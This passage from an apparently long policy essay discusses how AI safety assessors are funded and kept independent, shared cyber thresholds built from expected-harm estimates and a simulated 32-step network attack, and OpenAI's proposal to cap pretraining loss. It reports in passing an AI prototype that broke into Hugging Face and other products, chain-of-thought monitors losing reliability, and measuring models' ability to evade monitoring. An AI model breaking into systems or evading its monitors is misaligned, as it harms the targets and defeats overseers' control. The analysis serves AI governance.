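Taking money from developers can also compromise an assessor's independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture sells help with deploying AI, so it would have to show that this work does not give it a stake in Anthropic's success. METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by refusing payment. But they still depend on the companies for access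 and computing power, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. Unpaid assessors can still lose their access, which may matter more to them than a fee.

A levy on developers would fund outside assessors, and a legal right of entry would give them access. The US agency that examines national banks is funded mainly by fees on those banks, and a bank cannot avoid examination by refusing a particular examiner. Until such a law exists, a developer could at least sign a multi-year agreement with an assessor that it cannot end because of an unwelcome finding.

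Companies also have good reason to keep some information secret, because a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker and training methods are valuable to competitors. To protect such information, Charnock and colleagues recommend supervised work on site, limits on what assessors can take away, and cooling-off periods. Adjudication requires less disclosure to the public than most assessments, because the adjudicator could read everything and publish only the threshold, the decision and an outline of the reasons. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical without naming the products Astra had broken into. An outside body could have made the same announcement without revealing more.

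Delay is a more serious problem for projects with a fixed length. Apollo's work at OpenAI will last four months, but OpenAI released Astra within a month of announcing its doubts. An adjudicator could rule that quickly only if its assessors already knew the company's systems, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous. A deadline of two or three weeks might be realistic if the adjudicator's staff followed a model throughout its training. Under a rule-out standard, the safeguards would stay in place until the ruling, so a slow decision would cost the developer money but would not leave the public exposed.

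The hardest objection to answer is capture, where the people meant to check an industry come to serve it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. The field is small, and Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An official ruling from an adjudicator friendly to the company could be worse than no ruling, because the company could cite it to end criticism that would otherwise have continued.

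Government examiners would not necessarily be more impartial, since they might want jobs at the companies later, or a minister might press them to restrict a company for political reasons. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls on companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make a lenient assessor easier to identify. An adjudicator could do the same by rotating its members and publishing their dissents. It could also explain publicly how it interpreted the threshold's wording in each ruling, even when the test results have to stay secret. Critics could then check whether it had interpreted "many" or "novel" the same way for different companies' models.

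## Proposals for a common threshold that all companies would measure alike

Because companies define their thresholds differently, even an adjudicator that interpreted every word consistently might find one company's model over its threshold and clear an equally capable model from a rival. Two proposals from the second half of 2026 would have developers measure their models in the same way. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) described how to convert the companies' definitions into shared minimum thresholds. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text.

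### Why the companies' thresholds cannot be compared

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not use the same kind of threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm, which a model reaches by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy listed cyber operations as a possible danger and left the exact threshold for later, but Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 without having set one.

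A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets would therefore count as High at OpenAI. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much damage those attacks would add, and might conclude that the model was below its threshold. The companies also often use private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company can choose a laxer threshold and still claim to have made much the same promise as its rivals, which puts pressure on stricter companies to loosen theirs.

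### Converting a threshold into expected harm

For biological and cyber misuse, the proposed common unit is expected harm per year. An analyst lists the main ways in which attackers might use a model and calculates, for each one,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the damage from each success. The analyst does this once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. The difference, added up over all the kinds of attack, is the harm the model adds. A test score stands in for the part of *P* that depends on the model's ability.

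Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, succeed 1 per cent of the time, and cause $1 million in damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the expected harm rises to $240 million, so the model adds $140 million.

The last step multiplies the estimate by a factor for who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for freely downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. If the company in the example gave access only to vetted customers, and this cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm would be $14 million.

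Anterola and colleagues tried this with estimates, starting from a figure of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies added harm of roughly $67 billion a year if everyone could use the model.

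These figures are far too uncertain to base a release decision on. The researchers chose illustrative values for many of the inputs, including the effect of restricting access. The $1 billion benchmark is California's figure for a single incident, but the calculation covers a year of attacks. The calculation is more useful for identifying what an auditor would need to find out, such as how often a company's identity checks admit the wrong people and how often attackers get past its monitors.

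### A shared threshold for cyberattacks

The researchers based the lowest level of their proposed cyber threshold on AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and did not base any of the threshold on the dollar figures. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every company would have to use the same software around the model, the same budget of 100 million tokens, and a number of runs fixed in advance.

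| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the researchers regard the first successes as a real change in ability. They also thought a threshold of any success at all would be harder to dispute than a figure such as 5 per cent, which someone would have to justify.

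The proposal includes a statistical rule meant to stop one lucky run from deciding whether a model crosses the threshold. The rule uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method of calculating the range of true success rates consistent with the results of a small number of trials. Two successes in ten trials give a range of roughly 3 to 56 per cent. The model crosses the threshold if the bottom of the range is above zero.

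The rule doesn't work as intended, because the lower end of the estimated range for a model's success rate is above zero after any success. One success in ten attempts puts it at about 0.25 per cent, so the model counts as crossing the threshold. If the aim is to discount a single success, the rule needs a minimum rate, such as 1 per cent, and someone would have to justify that number.

A dangerous model that fails every run is a more serious problem. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31 per cent. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time, and its developer would then have no obligations under the shared threshold. As written, the threshold is a rule-in standard. A rule-out version would keep the safeguards on until the highest success rate consistent with the results fell below an agreed level. If that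 level were 5 per cent, a developer would need 72 failures and no successes, which is expensive but possible for a test that a computer can score.

The fixed budget makes results comparable, but attackers can spend more, and models' scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

The threshold is also looser than OpenAI's practice. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but on these results the shared threshold would have required no safeguards for it. The proposal is only a minimum, so companies could be stricter.

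They also proposed higher levels, for models that find software flaws by themselves and models that break into hardened targets. But they concluded that companies cannot yet share a threshold as high as OpenAI's Critical, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent. A shared threshold would therefore have done little to settle whether the prototype that attacked Hugging Face was Critical. They proposed no number for biology because there was too little evidence to support one. Even a finished threshold would need a law or a regulator to enforce it, since California punishes companies only for breaking their own frameworks.

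### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This does not require anyone to estimate harm or simulate an attack.

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score it, testers look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms,

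loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a loss that developers agree not to go below.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the chart in terms of natural logarithms, which allows a conversion.

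| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Small changes in the score can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki thinks that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction. If he is right, developers could use the loss as a warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which they cannot do with a threshold for biology or hacking. But the loss would not show them what the danger was. In the essay, Pachocki writes of the next abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The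 AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

There may be little time to agree on a limit. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden change might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI had only a small amount of test text.

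Before passing a limit, developers would have to reach "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which had become much less reliable with Astra. He neither said what such a successor would have to achieve nor proposed a first limit. He expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not say companies should stop there. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, returned to the idea on 30 November, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they too did not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it.

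This commitment could define its "if" precisely and still leave its "then" as vague as those in existing frameworks. Companies would argue less about whether a model had reached the limit and more about whether their monitoring was good enough for them to continue. The second question is harder for outsiders to judge, and a company would have a strong incentive to answer yes if its most valuable training run depended on the answer.

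### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but did not think the loss could serve as a limit by itself.

The companies' scores are not comparable, because each company tests on its own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. OpenAI has a good reason for using private text, because public test material often ends up in models' training data, as Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains. An outside body could run every company's model on one secret collection of text, though it would have to keep the text secret from the companies too.

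The models also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model seems to have passed the point at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI researchers said that such a correction would not be hard.

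No correction of this kind can account for later training. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without changing that loss. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's example was GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists other models from the same comparison. The last two columns of the table apply invented limits to Kaplan's figures.

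| Model | Loss | Capability index | Below a loss limit of 0.89? | Above an index limit of 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

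This gap could be dangerous. A test of how well the July prototype's underlying model predicts code would probably not have revealed the persistence and teamwork that made the attack on Hugging Face possible.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026) describes a related problem in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods and might then move ahead very quickly once they had permission to continue.

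A company could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily worsen a model's score while barely reducing the abilities that matter. For example, a developer might exclude material resembling the test code from its training data. The reply was that most other measures would be even easier to manipulate. That may be true, but companies have so far used the loss mainly as a research tool, so they have had little reason to distort it.

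Kaplan proposed combining measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate more directly to the danger, but developers have found them much harder to measure.

### Precision and relevance

Laws in California and the EU already rely on the amount of computing used in training, a measure that is precise but only loosely tied to danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that different kinds of training produce different amounts of ability from the same computing power. Pretraining loss is a better measure in one respect, because it falls when a company finds a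 more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if it uses no extra computing power.

Loss is still an indirect measure. Patel (2026), writing about forecasting model performance, calls it "only weakly tied" to the abilities developers care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model that is right more often can even have a higher loss, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose one model ranks the right token first nine times out of ten, giving it a probability of 90 per cent each time, but gives the right token only 0.1 per cent the tenth time. Its average loss is 0.79. Another model ranks the right token first eight times out of ten, giving it 70 per cent each time, and gives it 20 per cent the other two times. This model is right less often, but its average loss is 0.61.

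The result of a precise test can also depend on which measure is used. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose that developers choose a measure of AI progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. On OpenAI's loss data, the trend broke in February 2026. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability showed no break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure correctly, choose different measures, and disagree about whether AI progress had sped up.

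If OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt at a particular loss, nobody would have needed to argue about the words "many" and "novel" after the Hugging Face breach. But if the prototype's loss had been slightly above the limit, OpenAI could have truthfully said that the prototype had not reached the threshold, even though it had just broken into another company. The vaguer definition of Critical at least made the attack relevant evidence. A threshold that describes the danger can take account of events that nobody planned as tests, which matters more than numerical precision when deciding whether a model is safe to develop.

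A precise measure such as loss is better suited to deciding when a company must assess whether a model is dangerous. Developers could agree to test a model for the named dangers each time its loss fell by a set amount, and to publish their conclusions before training it further. Anthropic's first policy used effective compute in much this way. The loose connection between loss and danger would then matter less, because a false alarm would lead to a round of testing instead of a halt. A model would never count as safe just because its loss had not yet reached the next testing point. Reinforcement learning would need its own testing points, perhaps based on the computing power used in that stage or on an index of capability. Otherwise a company could train a model like o3 from the same starting point as GPT-4o without having to test it again.
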